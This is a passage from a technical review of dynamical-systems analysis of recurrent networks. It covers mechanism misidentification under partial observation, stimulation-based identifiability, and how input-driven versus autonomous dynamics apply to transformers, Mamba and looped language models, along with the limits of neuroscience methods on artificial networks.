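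In an automated search, a language model then wrote and revised the code for hundreds of candidate models. The search had access to the sensory drive and chose models by how well they predicted activity under familiar kinds of stimuli. The best model's error was almost ten times smaller than those of standard forecasting methods, but its mechanism was wrong. The model relied on recurrence in the late pretectum, a visual area whose simulated units have no connections with each other, instead of on the signals arriving from the previous area. It also performed much worse on a new combination of movements.

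When the researchers specified which connections existed, but not their strengths, the search found a model that predicted the new stimulus much better, and the error in its estimated connections was more than 30 times smaller. The specified connections already ruled out recurrence within the late pretectum, so the search did not discover this itself. But it did recover which of the incoming connections were excitatory or inhibitory, along with their relative strengths, none of which had been specified.

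### When most of the circuit is missing

Researchers usually record only a small fraction of a brain's neurons. *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics* (Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can lead them to infer the wrong mechanism even when the input is known. Qian and colleagues compared two simulated networks that add up an input over time. One was a line attractor, which stores the total through recurrent feedback. The other was a feedforward chain, in which each pattern of activity triggers the next without feedback.

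The researchers recorded 5% of the neurons in each network and fitted a linear model with five hidden dimensions to each set of recordings. The models reproduced the recordings very well, but they represented both networks as line attractors. An earlier study had counted a network as an approximate line attractor if its slowest timescale was more than twice as long as the next. In both fitted models, the slowest timescale was more than 64 times as long as the next, although all the eigenvalues of the chain's recurrent matrix were zero.

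A smaller example shows how the false feedback arises. Suppose a recorded unit adds up the last ten inputs, nine of which reach it through a chain of nine unrecorded units. The inputs are white noise, and the researcher measures them perfectly. Successive totals share nine of their ten inputs, so regressing the next state on the current state and input gives a self-weight of 0.9 and an input weight of 1. This model explains 91% of the variance. But when the input stops, the real unit is silent after ten steps, while the fitted one still has 35% of its activity.

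A model with enough hidden dimensions could represent the chain correctly. But researchers usually choose the smallest model that fits well, and a small model can produce a long memory only through strong feedback. Qian and colleagues prove that for a chain receiving white noise, the fitted model's eigenvalues approach those of a line attractor as the chain gets longer and the model stays the same size, with the largest approaching 1 and the others 0.

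The error arises in networks that briefly amplify activity as they pass it from one pattern to another. When the original network was instead a line attractor with symmetric connections, the fitted model usually recovered it correctly. In nonlinear examples, four fitting methods produced attractors that the original networks didn't have, including limit cycles, and adding hidden units to the fitted networks didn't solve the problem.

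The success of InputDSA does not necessarily conflict with these results. Huang and colleagues tested it on networks with as many as 1,000 dimensions while recording only two, but those networks had random connections, and the test was whether InputDSA could group similar ones together. A method can do that and still misidentify a feedforward chain. Qian and colleagues also found that adding past recordings as extra dimensions, a common way to compensate for missing neurons, did not seem to distinguish their two networks.

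Most methods for separating inputs from autonomous dynamics, including the residual method, need repeated trials. Animals that behave freely may never repeat a trial, so some researchers have focused on single recordings. Qian and colleagues recommend checking any proposed attractor by disturbing the neural activity directly.

### What stimulation adds

Tolle and colleagues prove what can and can't be inferred from recordings under ideal conditions, and how much stimulation helps. In their model, a few hidden variables follow a nonlinear rule with fresh Gaussian noise at every step, and the recordings are a function of these variables plus measurement noise. Without measurement noise, different hidden states must produce different recordings.

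Without stimulation, if two such models produce recordings with the same statistics, one can turn the hidden variables of either model into those of the other by stretching, rotating, shearing and shifting them. These operations preserve the number of fixed points and the eigenvalues at each of them. But they can change which variable seems to influence which. Take two hidden variables that follow

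x₁(t+1) = 0.9 x₁(t) + noise

x₂(t+1) = 0.4 x₁(t) + 0.5 x₂(t) + noise

Here x₁ influences x₂. If we define z = x₂ − x₁, subtracting the first equation from the second gives z(t+1) = 0.5 z(t) + noise, so x₁ and z don't influence each other. Both descriptions fit the same recordings. If x₁ belonged to another brain region, only the first description would include an input from that region.

Stimulation can settle the question. Suppose an experimenter forces x₁ to a new value. If the first description is correct, x₂ stays the same at that moment and begins to change one step later. If x₁ and z are the real variables, z stays the same, so x₂ must jump at the same time as x₁. Tolle and colleagues prove that enough interventions of this kind determine the hidden variables, except for their order, scale and zero point. For every pair of variables, at least one intervention must control one but not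 the other.

In the opening example, the copying unit and its slowly changing input together follow the rule x(t+1) = 0.9 x(t) + e(t). The theorem can establish this rule, but not whether the persistence comes from the unit or its input. Forcing the unit to a new value would show that a self-weight of 0.9 is wrong, because the unit would return to copying its input one step later. But the theorem doesn't cover a model that includes the unrecorded input as a second hidden variable, since the recordings don't reveal that variable's current value. For the same reason, it doesn't cover many cases like those of Qian and colleagues, where the recorded neurons don't fully determine the network's state.

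Tolle and colleagues tested their method on simulations of the three decision models. With stimulation, a nonlinear model recovered the correct flow field for all three. A linear model recovered the first two but merged the two stable points of the third into one. For the third model, the match between the estimated and true hidden trajectories rose from close to chance with no stimulations to nearly perfect with about 600. Stimulation also sends the state to places it would otherwise rarely visit, which helps because the theorem applies only to the region that the recordings cover.

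When the model could use the whole recording, it reconstructed the activity with near-maximum accuracy even if its hidden dynamics were wrong, so this usual measure of success was almost useless for detecting failure. A better test was to give the model only the starting state and the stimulation and have it predict the rest of the trial. Its accuracy on this test closely followed how well it had recovered the true dynamics.

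This test was also used on recordings from the brain of a person with epilepsy. For a stimulation site left out of training, the nonlinear model's predictions had a correlation of 0.71 with the recorded responses, compared with 0.37 for the linear model. This comparison involved just ten trials, and the site was only 3.5 millimetres from one used in training. The theorem also doesn't cover untested sites, and it assumes that stimulation completely overrides a variable's past, which electrical pulses may not do.

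The simulations suggest that such experiments could be improved by varying the pulses. For the same total number of pulses, varying their strength improved the recovered dynamics considerably, and varying their timing also helped. Pulses of fixed strength at regular intervals gave the worst results, and according to Tolle and colleagues, those are typical of existing stimulation datasets.

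## Does the distinction carry over to language models?

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word, from the text before it. Before asking whether its weights or its inputs determine its internal trajectory, we have to decide what counts as a step, a state and an input. These choices were mostly obvious for the recurrent networks described so far. For language models, they depend on the design, and some designs allow more than one set of choices.

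### Where the loops are

Most language models are transformers. A transformer holds a vector for each token and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each with its own weights. Each layer adds to every vector the output of attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and then the output of a small network that works on each vector separately. Researchers call the running total for a token its residual stream. Information moves only from earlier layers to later ones, so there is no recurrence within one pass.

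One can still treat the layers as time steps and the residual stream as a trajectory. But each layer has different weights, so no single flow field applies to the whole path, and the text enters only as the starting state. If the analyst follows just one token's vector, however, attention supplies information from earlier tokens at every layer, so those tokens look more like ongoing input.

A transformer runs in a real loop when it generates text, adding each new token to the text and running again with the same weights on the longer text. *The Internal Dynamics of Decisions* (2026) points out that the text is the only state that persists between these steps, because the vectors that attention reads from earlier positions are functions of the text. After the prompt, the loop receives no outside input unless the model picks its tokens at random, in which case the draws act as a noise input.

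*On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) proves that a transformer must eventually repeat itself forever if it always picks the most likely token and reads only a limited window of recent text. There are finitely many possible windows, so one must recur, and everything after it then repeats. The paper uses this to explain why models get stuck in repetitive loops, but the argument can't explain why they do so quickly. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a window of 1,000, there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible windows, and the argument only guarantees a repeat within about that many tokens. A model that repeats a phrase after a few dozen tokens does so because of its particular weights.

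Two other designs have recurrence built in. State-space models, such as Mamba, process text one token at a time and carry a fixed-size state. Looped models, also called recurrent-depth models, are transformers that send their vectors through the same block of layers several times before making a prediction.

| Design | One step | State | Input | Same weights at each step? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, across layers | One layer | Token vectors | The text, as the starting state | No |
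| Transformer, while writing | One new token | The text so far | None after the prompt, apart from random draws | Yes |
| Mamba | One token | Each layer's stored state | The token | Yes, but the token changes how much state carries over |
| Looped model | One loop | Token vectors | The text, either at every loop or only as the starting state | Yes |

### Moving the state inside a transformer

In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) treated layers as time steps. They recorded the last token's residual stream twice per layer in Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, for 1,000 passages of Wikipedia text. This gave 64 steps of 4,096 numbers each. Most of the 4,096 values were strongly correlated from one step to the next, and the state moved further per step in the last third of the model. Some of this continuity is built in, because each layer adds to the vector instead of replacing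 it.

When they plotted each value against its own rate of change, the average path made 10.74 rotations over the 64 steps, compared with about zero when they shuffled the layers. This is limited evidence about the mechanism because, as with the pendulum, any value that repeatedly rises and falls will tend to circle in such a plot.

To look for attractors, they found the two directions in which the residual stream varied most and laid a grid, typically ten points by ten, over the plane that these directions span. They converted each grid point back into a full vector, substituted it for the real one at a chosen layer, and followed the state over the next 12 steps. The prompt for this test was a single line from the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

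According to the results section, the state recovered best from moves at layers 7, 15 and 23, while moves at layer 0 or layer 31 often left it far from its usual path. The abstract and discussion instead place the attractor-like behaviour in the lower layers, and the paper has no explanation for the difference. Even where the state moved back towards its usual path, it had not fully rejoined it by the last layer.

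If a moved state returns only partway to its usual path, that can't establish an attractor, because an attractor is defined by where states end up in the long run under the same rule. Here the rule changes at every layer and the run ends after 64 steps. If the gap between the moved state and the usual path shrinks by 2% per step, 27% of it remains at the end, and we can't distinguish it at that point from a gap that would never shrink below 27%.

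The moves also erased most of what the vector held about the prompt, because converting a grid point back into a full vector sets the other 4,094 directions to their average over all passages and layers. If the earlier tokens' vectors were left alone, attention could have restored some of that information from them, and the recovery would then depend as much on the input as on the weights. Fernando and Guitchounts acknowledge that such large moves may not show how a model responds to subtler changes, and they suggest adding noise or swapping activations between texts instead.

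### A comparison with the cortex

*The Internal Dynamics of Decisions*, a preprint from October 2026 that has not been peer-reviewed, treats tokens as time. It compares recordings from three sets of animals with five transformers of between 1.5 and 9 billion parameters. The comparison rests on two quantities:

input share = R²(next state from input)

autonomous share = R²(next state from state and input) − R²(next state from input)

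R² is the fraction of variance that a linear regression explains. If state and input overlap, these formulas count the whole overlap as part of the input share. The preprint calls a system input-dominated if its input share is the larger of the two and autonomous-dominated otherwise.

The language models processed short statements whose truth depended on a two-step lookup. The state was the model's activity at a chosen layer over the last 12 tokens, and the input was the eight main components of those tokens' input embeddings. For the animals, the input was two task variables, such as the time since an offer and that time scaled by the offer's value.

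| System | Input share | Autonomous share |
|---|---|---|
| Rat orbitofrontal cortex, deciding whether to wait for a reward | 0.10 | 0.73 |
| Monkey entorhinal cortex, navigating mentally | 0.002 | 0.24 |
| Rat frontal cortex and striatum, counting clicks | below 0.08 | about 0.27 |
| Five language models | 0.48 to 0.56 | 0.26 to 0.33 |

All three sets of recordings were autonomous-dominated, and all five models were input-dominated. But the models' autonomous shares are about the same as those of the second and third sets of recordings, so in those comparisons the labels differ only because the chosen input explains more in the models. The preprint warns against comparing the sizes of these numbers between brains and models.

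The label also depends on how many dimensions the input has. In the two models the preprint re-examined, cutting the input from eight dimensions to two reduced the input's share from 0.56 and 0.58 to 0.19 and 0.20, making both models autonomous-dominated. Expanding the orbitofrontal input from two dimensions to eight raised its share only from 0.086 to 0.138. The original contrast held when both cases used eight dimensions.

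Matching the number of input dimensions doesn't make the inputs equally informative, as the preprint acknowledges. The models' eight components come from the text they were reading, while the rats' eight are different functions of time and one task variable. Signals from the rest of the rats' brains could also count as autonomous dynamics, as in the earlier examples with unrecorded inputs.

A large autonomous share doesn't require recurrence either. In the preprint's tests on simulated systems, a feedforward chain had an autonomous share similar to a recurrent network's, because each stage predicts the next. In the transformers, attention spreads information from earlier tokens to later ones, which also helps the current state predict the next.

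The preprint therefore uses another measure, the largest eigenvalue of the recurrent matrix, which it estimates with the method behind InputDSA. In the rats that counted clicks, this eigenvalue rose from about 0.90 to 0.93 after the animal committed to a choice, which fits the transition that Luo and colleagues had reported in the same recordings. The preprint also tested for a rise as the language models generated tokens around the answer, and none of the 54 tests was significant. But the median rise per session in the rats was only 0.016, and the confidence intervals for the models were between 0.5 and 2.9 wide, so the tests could hardly have detected a rise of that size.

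### Varying only the architecture

Brains and language models differ in far more than recurrence, so the preprint also compares small trained networks that differ only in their design. Three designs were recurrent and three were feedforward, including a small transformer. All of them learned two versions of the click-counting task, one with clicks until the end of the trial and one with a silent delay before the response. The networks reached almost the same accuracy, 94.3% to 94.9% without the delay and 92.6% to 93.2% with it in the first set of runs.

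Each network's commitment time was the moment when its probability for one choice passed 0.9 and stayed above 0.5 until the end. In all four runs, the largest eigenvalue rose more after that moment in the recurrent networks than in the feedforward ones. With the delay, every recurrent design had a larger median change (+0.008 to +0.116) than any feedforward design (−0.017 to +0.003). Without the delay, only one recurrent design exceeded the feedforward design with the largest change, and the difference between the two groups disappeared when each network's own commitment time was replaced with that of an ideal observer hearing the same clicks.

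This is the preprint's best evidence that recurrence measurably affects the dynamics, though it comes from six small designs and one kind of task. It also weakens the comparison with the cortex, because the variance shares used to label the brains and the language models did not reliably distinguish recurrent from feedforward networks that were otherwise identical.

### When the token sets the recurrence

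A Mamba layer updates its state h with a rule that resembles the linear network from earlier:

h(t) = Aₜ h(t−1) + Bₜ x(t)

The difference is in the subscripts. As *Controllability Analysis of State Space-based Language Model* (2025) explains, earlier state-space models used the same matrices at every step, whereas in Mamba the matrices depend on the current input, as does a step size, Δ. In a simplified version with a single number as its state, the rule becomes

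h(t) = e^(−Δ) h(t−1) + (1 − e^(−Δ)) x(t)

A token that produces Δ = 0.1 makes the layer keep 90% of its state and take in 10% of the new signal. A token that produces Δ = 2.3 makes it keep 10% and take in 90%. The slow unit with a = 0.9 and the fast one with a = 0.1 could therefore be the same Mamba unit processing different tokens. At Δ = 0, the layer keeps its whole state and takes in nothing from the token, which *Sessa* (2026) calls freezing time.

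The fraction of an old state that remains after a stretch of text is e raised to minus the sum of the Δ values over that stretch. A hundred tokens at Δ = 0.1 leave less than 0.005% of the state, but a hundred at Δ = 0.001 leave 90%. *Sessa* proves that a Mamba layer forgets exponentially fast if it can't keep Δ near zero over long stretches.

In such a model, changing the input also changes the recurrence. The weights determine how each token maps to Δ, and the text determines which values of Δ occur. A variance share that assumes one fixed recurrent matrix would average over steps with very different matrices and miss the main way a token affects the path.

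The earlier test for forgetting, which runs the same inputs from two different states, still works. In the lowest layer, Δ depends only on the tokens, so the gap between the two states shrinks by the same fraction whatever the states are. Higher layers take their input from the layers below, so their Δ values can differ between the two runs until the lower layers' outputs match.

Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, ran what amounts to this test. Their measure, Effective Remembrance, compares a model's predictions after a full text and after the same text with its beginning cut off. Mamba normally starts from a state of zero, so cutting the beginning is equivalent to resetting the state to zero at the cut and leaving the later inputs unchanged. The measure is 0 if the two predictions are identical and 1 if they have nothing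 in common.

They tested Mamba models on texts of 8,192 tokens, four times the length used in training. A value above zero isn't a fault in itself, because good predictions sometimes require remembering something from thousands of tokens ago. But models whose predictions got worse on long texts depended heavily on the earliest tokens, although one would expect recent tokens to matter far more.

Buitrago Ruiz and Gu attribute this to states that the models never reached in training. In a Mamba-2 model with 130 million parameters, the values in the state were spread almost twice as widely after 8,192 tokens as after 2,048, the length of the training texts. If they are right, training from a wider range of starting states should fix the problem, even without longer texts.

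They tried this by starting the model from the state left by an unrelated text. After 500 further training steps, about 0.1% of the original training, models trained on sequences of 2,000 tokens could handle 128,000 and depended less on distant tokens. The state was larger at almost every position after the extra training, so its size was not the cause. How strongly an early state affects a Mamba model therefore depends on the states that occurred in training as well as on the model's architecture.

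*First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) also gives early text a special role, but it treats the model's depth as time. It proves that the vectors in an idealised, very deep Mamba model converge exponentially towards an attractor that the first token determines. The proof covers the limit of infinitely many small steps, and the paper does not establish how closely real models, which have a limited number of layers, follow it. Because the two studies measure time differently, neither result implies the other.

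### Looped models and constant input

Looped models resemble the networks that Sussillo and Barak analysed more closely than other language models do. In Huginn, a few ordinary layers first turn the text into vectors, e. A block of layers then updates a state z, which starts out random:

z(r+1) = F(z(r), e)

Feeding e back in at every loop is called input injection. The weights and e stay the same from loop to loop, so each text has its own flow field and may have its own fixed points. In a linear version, z(r+1) = a z(r) + e, the state approaches e/(1 − a) from any starting point if a is between −1 and 1. If a = 1, the state grows by e at every loop and never settles.

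Ouro, another looped model, has no injection, so the text enters only as the starting state. If Ouro converged to the same state from every starting state, it would lose the text and be useless. Such convergence is harmless in Huginn because e enters again at every loop.

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) ran four looped models on 256 school-level maths problems and measured how far each state was from the state after 128 loops. The three models with injection, including Huginn, settled quickly, while Ouro kept drifting. In those three models, most tokens reached fixed points when measured once per loop. Within each loop, though, the state moved through the same cycle from layer to layer, so whether it counts as stationary depends on how often it is measured.

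These models differ in many ways, so Blayney and colleagues also built untrained 12-layer models with and without injection. None of the versions without injection settled. Most of those with injection did, but the ones that rescaled their activity as Ouro does were unstable.

They tested stability more directly in a small model by replacing the matrix that carries the state from loop to loop with a single number, corresponding to a in the linear example. They trained versions with values from 0.25 to 1, using up to 16 loops. With a value of 1, the state kept growing, and predictions got worse once the model ran for more loops than in training. With 0.25, both stayed steady for up to 128 loops. In three existing models that other researchers had converted into looped models, the largest eigenvalue of the carry-over matrix was between 0.45 and 0.52. At 0.52, less than 4% of a difference between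 two starting states would remain after five loops, if the nonlinear part of the update added nothing.

*Solve the Loop* (2026) makes a similar argument for nonlinear models. If each loop multiplies the state's distance from a fixed point by at most L, the distance after T loops is at most Lᵀ times the original. The result assumes that L is below 1, and Ouro's drift suggests that trained models don't always satisfy this.

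### How training creates the fixed points

Two models with the same architecture can also differ in whether they settle. In *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II*, Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained models with five loops in two ways. The first method computed the training signal through all five loops. The second computed it through only the last two, which trains the model to improve from its current state. When they ran each model for 64 loops, perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose by more than 25% with the first method and by at most 2% with the second.

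Their other test resembles an input swap. The newest token attends to the vectors of earlier tokens, which act as an external input that changes from loop to loop. Huang, Shi and colleagues replaced this input with the earlier tokens' final vectors at every loop. They prove that the newest token still reaches the same fixed point if the earlier tokens converge and each of the newest token's own updates shrinks differences between states.

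The replacement cut accuracy on the maths problems from 50.6% to 21.2% in a 1.6-billion-parameter model trained through every loop at a fixed depth. Models trained with varying numbers of loops, and a training signal from only the last few, stayed within 0.4 points of their original benchmark average. The path that the earlier tokens took therefore mattered in the fixed-depth model but hardly at all in the others.

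Tokens also settle at different times. Huang, Shi and colleagues counted a token in Huginn as settled once its state changed by less than 2% per loop. Later tokens sometimes settled before earlier ones, and a token's position correlated only weakly (0.14) with how long it took to settle. Content seems to matter more than position. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025), which introduced Huginn, reports that the key words of a question converged most slowly. When the model could stop once its predictions had almost stopped changing, it took 3.5 more loops on average for questions about moral scenarios than for high-school maths.

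### Starting states, orbits and wrong answers

Huginn's developers also restarted the loop from several random states and found that each token's trajectory took a similar form every time. This was true even of tokens that didn't settle, some of which followed closed orbits while others drifted steadily in one direction. The evidence is limited to example trajectories for selected tokens, but it suggests that the text and the weights determine the kind of path as well as where it ends.

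A model might ignore its starting state because it was trained from random ones. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part I* (2026) compared random starts with starting directly from e in matched models of 730 million parameters. Random starts scored 1.22 points higher on the maths problems and 3.34 points higher on a science test, but direct starts scored higher on six of the ten benchmarks. So good performance doesn't require random starts. The study didn't run its models from several starting states, so it doesn't show whether training with random starts makes the path depend less on the starting state.

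The purpose of the orbits is also unclear. The paper on Huginn suggests that they might help with arithmetic and that drifts might count loops. *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* (2026) raises the possibility that such motion is instead a leftover that fades slowly after the useful computation has finished. One could test this by removing the motion from the state partway through and checking whether the answer changes. Blayney and colleagues found that tokens that never reach a fixed point are rare, which limits how much of the computation the orbits could explain.

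*Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026) treats arrival at a fixed point as the sign that a model has finished reasoning. However, a model that has finished may still have the wrong answer. *Input-Conditioned Search for Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Recursive Reasoners* (2026) tracked the internal state of models that solve problems by updating that state repeatedly. It kept the weights and the problem fixed and turned off the rule that normally stops the loop. Some wrong answers persisted while the state was almost stationary, and some correct ones appeared while it was still moving.

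## Where do neuroscience methods mislead when applied to artificial networks?

A researcher can read every weight, input and hidden state of an artificial network from the computer's memory, so many of the estimates neuroscientists make from recordings are unnecessary, and some are worse than a simple calculation.

In a tanh network, the recurrent Jacobian at any step is the matrix W with each row multiplied by 1 − x², where x is the new activity of that row's unit. The input Jacobian is B with its rows multiplied by the same numbers. Calculating them requires no regression or repeated trials. A researcher can also rerun a network with the same random noise, so the push and swap tests described earlier don't need averaging over trials.

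A regression can give a very different slope from the exact one. Suppose pulses of size 3 switch the tanh unit with self-weight 2 back and forth between its resting states every 100 steps. Regressing the next state on the current state and the pulse gives the current state a weight of 1.00, as if the unit were a perfect accumulator. But the exact slope at either resting state is only 0.17, as calculated earlier, so small pushes soon fade. The regression fits a single line to two clusters of states, so its slope reflects the gap between the clusters, not how states change within each one. However, a researcher who calculated the exact slope at only one resting state would not learn that the unit has another.

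### What counts as a constraint

Full access also changes what a failed test means. An animal can rewire its motor cortex only to a limited extent in an hour or two, so when monkeys can't reverse their neural activity, researchers learn something about the circuit, the signals the animals can send it, or both. An artificial network will probably learn the reversed path if the researcher lets training change every weight, much as Gurnani and colleagues' networks learned both kinds of decoder equally well once their recurrent weights could change. If the researcher freezes the recurrent weights, the researcher has imposed the constraint as part of the experiment's design.

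A yes-or-no reversal test on a frozen network can reveal little, because the weights, the input channels and the limits on the inputs determine whether a reversed path is possible, and the researcher knows all three in advance. If the researcher trains the inputs instead of calculating them, a failure to reverse the path may only mean that training didn't find a solution that exists.

The best defence of the test is that it can measure which inputs are enough for a reversal and how much the weights have to change without them. The table covers the two rotating networks described earlier, one of which keeps 95% of its state at each step and the other 10%. It shows the smallest change to the recurrent weights that lets each network go round a circle of radius 1, for different limits on the input's size. The size of the change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the recurrent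 weights.

| Largest input allowed | Keeps 95%, natural direction | Keeps 95%, backwards | Keeps 10%, natural direction | Keeps 10%, backwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.80 | 1.13 | 1.17 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.52 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.32 |

With inputs limited to 0.1, the first network can run in its natural direction without any change to its weights, but running backwards requires a weight change of 0.80, or 60% of the size of the original weights. The second network requires almost the same change for both directions, so most of its difficulty does not come from reversal.

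These figures are exact because the networks are linear. In a trained nonlinear network, a researcher could penalise weight changes during retraining and raise the penalty until the network fails. This would give only an upper limit on the smallest change needed, since a different training method might succeed with a smaller one.

The result also needs a baseline, because a large weight change after reversal training might mean only that the new path was complicated. Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained networks from random starting weights and found that harder versions of each of their four tasks produced larger weight changes. Retraining the same network on an unfamiliar path of similar complexity that follows the natural direction would show how much of the change was due to the reversal.

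### A chip with nothing hidden

Standard neuroscience analyses can fail to explain a system even when researchers can observe every part of it. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried such analyses on the MOS 6502, a processor that engineers understand at every level, from its transistors to the instructions it carries out. They used a simulation to record the state of all 3,510 transistors while the chip started up the video games *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*.

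The first test was to disable the transistors one at a time. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Some of the others stopped only one game, because that game happened to depend on them while it was starting up. These transistors carry out simple operations such as addition, so it would be wrong to conclude that the chip contains *Donkey Kong* transistors.

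The chip's wiring was the same for all three games, and it behaved differently because it read a different program from memory. If we treat the processor as the network, the wiring corresponds to the weights and the program is an input. Calling a component a *Donkey Kong* transistor mistakenly credits the fixed circuit with a difference that came from its input.

Other analyses found real structure in the processor without explaining how it computes. A few transistors responded strongly to the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, but none of the five examples that Jonas and Kording show directly helped set it. They also used Granger causality, which tests whether the past activity of one region improves predictions of another's. It correctly showed that the registers, which hold numbers temporarily, affect the accumulator, where results collect. But in *Pitfall* it missed the accumulator's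 influence on the registers. When they reduced the activity of all the transistors to six dimensions, some dimensions closely followed the processor's clock and the signal for reading or writing memory.

Readers disagreed about how much the study showed. According to *Could a neuroscientist understand a computer?* (2017), *The Economist* called neuroscience's toolkit "faulty" on its cover. That goes too far, since several of the findings were correct. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) says more specifically that the methods never recovered the chip's functional blocks, such as its arithmetic unit and instruction decoder. In a forum post named after the paper, *Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor?*, Subutai thought the conclusion had long been obvious and that the paper offered no good alternative.

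A more serious objection is that brains aren't processors. Jonas and Kording agree that this calls for caution, but they see little reason to expect the same methods to be more meaningful on brains. Like brains, trained networks have units with graded activity and many connections, but researchers can inspect and change everything in them, as with the chip.

The choice of behaviour may also have made the analyses look worse. The simulation covered only the start of each game, and Jonas and Kording acknowledge that disabling transistors might have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation. Such repetition is hard to arrange in an animal but easy in an artificial network, because the researcher can choose inputs that require only one operation.

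The study is weaker evidence against flow-field analysis. Jonas and Kording didn't search for fixed points, and they mention subspace identification among the newer methods that might give more insight. In Sussillo and Barak's flip-flop network, finding fixed points and applying pulses of gradually increasing size did explain how the network stored and switched its memories. However, that task involves only three bits, and the chip study suggests that a method can work on a small problem without explaining a system with many interacting parts.

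### Does one network speak for others?

Even a correct explanation of one network may not apply to another trained on the same task. In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) trained 2,880 networks on each of three tasks: the 3-bit flip-flop, generating sine waves, and adding up one of two noisy signals while ignoring the other. They varied the type of recurrent unit, activation function, number of units, penalty on large weights and random starting weights.

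One comparison of recurrent networks measured how well a linear transformation could match one network's activity to another's. By this measure, trained networks tended to group by type or activation function, even though all of them had learned the task. Training sometimes mattered less than the activation function. Trained and untrained networks with ReLU units, which have no upper limit on their activity, were on average more similar to each other than to tanh networks. A close match between a model's activity and a brain's could therefore reflect the kind of unit in the model rather than the computation it performs.

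The second comparison used fixed points. For the flip-flop task, Maheswaranathan and colleagues started each network 100 times from just beside each fixed point and recorded where it went. The resulting graphs of routes between fixed points, which ignored the points' exact positions, were very similar across all network types. In the sine-wave task, every frequency had one fixed point with an oscillation around it, and the arrangement of these points didn't differ systematically between network types.

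The agreement was less complete in the third task. All the networks formed an approximate line attractor, but its structure varied with the activation function. Simple recurrent networks added up the signal along a single direction, while networks with gates, which control how much of the old state carries over, did so along several.

Two of Maheswaranathan and colleagues' choices favoured finding agreement between networks. In the flip-flop comparison, they left out networks that didn't have the most common number of fixed points. These were less than 10% of the total but the clearest cases of disagreement. In all three tasks, they set any input that changed over time to zero when searching for fixed points. The shared structure they found therefore describes the networks between pulses or without the noisy signals, and the networks could still have differed in how they responded to those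 inputs.

When trained networks share a structure, it might be the only way to do the task, or just the one that training usually finds. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* tested this by training networks one after another and penalising each for activity that a linear model could predict from the earlier networks. The later networks still solved the tasks, but without fixed-point attractors. They held information in patterns of activity that kept changing, and some did better than the usual solutions under difficult, unfamiliar conditions. Fixed points are therefore common in these tasks because of how researchers normally train networks.

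Ordinary training can produce different solutions too. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) describes several tasks that networks with identical training settings solved in qualitatively different ways.

Huang and colleagues used 3,400 networks to study what makes such differences larger or smaller. They usually trained 50 per condition and stopped when the networks reached a similar error. They compared dynamics with DSA, which aligns linear models of two networks' activity. Because the order of units is arbitrary, they relabelled one network's units to match the other's as closely as possible before comparing weights. To compare behaviour, they tested the networks on longer trials than those in training and measured how much the errors varied.

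| Change | Differences in dynamics | Differences in weights | Differences in behaviour on longer trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | Smaller | Larger | Smaller |
| Training that reshapes the network more | Smaller | Larger | Larger |
| More units | Smaller | Smaller | Smaller |
| Penalty that simplifies the weights | Smaller | Smaller | Smaller |

As the task got harder, through more input and output channels, a longer memory period or an additional output, the networks' dynamics became more alike while their weights became less alike. The weights could therefore generate the trajectory in each of 50 networks even if they differed from one network to the next.

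In the second row, the networks that changed most in training had more similar dynamics on the task, but their errors varied more when the trials became longer. Networks with similar dynamics on familiar inputs can therefore generalise differently to new ones.

A researcher who has explained one network should repeat the analysis on others trained from different starting weights. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* recommends this because it found several internal structures for a single task.

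### When the largest patterns don't produce the output

Networks trained on the same task can also differ in how closely their main patterns of activity relate to their output. Schuessler, Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues, in *Aligned and oblique dynamics in recurrent neural networks*, trace much of this difference to the size of the output weights, which form the network's decoder. If w is the list of output weights and x is the hidden state, the output is

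z = ρ |w| |x|

where |w| and |x| are the sizes of the two lists and ρ is the correlation between them. Suppose the output has to be 1 and the activity has a size of 10. With output weights of size 0.1, the correlation must be 1, so the activity has to point in the direction that the decoder uses. With output weights of size 10, the correlation must be only 0.01, and nearly all the activity can do something else. Schuessler and colleagues call the first kind of dynamics aligned and the second oblique.

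In one task, networks had to produce a signal that rotated clockwise or anticlockwise, depending on a brief cue. In a network that started training with small output weights, the two largest patterns of activity reproduced the output with an R² of 0.99. In a network that started with large output weights, the R² was 0.005, and a good reconstruction took eight patterns. The second network's two largest patterns rotated in the same direction for both cues, although its outputs rotated in opposite directions. A researcher who plotted only those two patterns would miss the part of the activity that performs the task.

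Pushing the state along the output direction could also mislead. In the oblique network, this caused a large immediate error, but the output soon returned to normal. The same push caused a smaller immediate error in the aligned network, but the effect lasted. An experimenter who measured only the immediate output would therefore think the oblique network was more fragile. A push along the largest patterns shifted the timing of the rotation in both networks.

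Schuessler and colleagues found that oblique networks differed more from each other than aligned ones did across five tasks, though they compared only five networks of each kind per task. This gap in variability was largest for the rotation task and smallest for the flip-flop task, which may help explain why solutions to the flip-flop task looked so universal in the earlier study. Consistent with this, Huang and colleagues found that the setting that made their networks change more in training also scaled down the output and made the dynamics more alike. Standard software starts with large output weights, so a modeller who accepts the default may get more varied solutions without choosing them.

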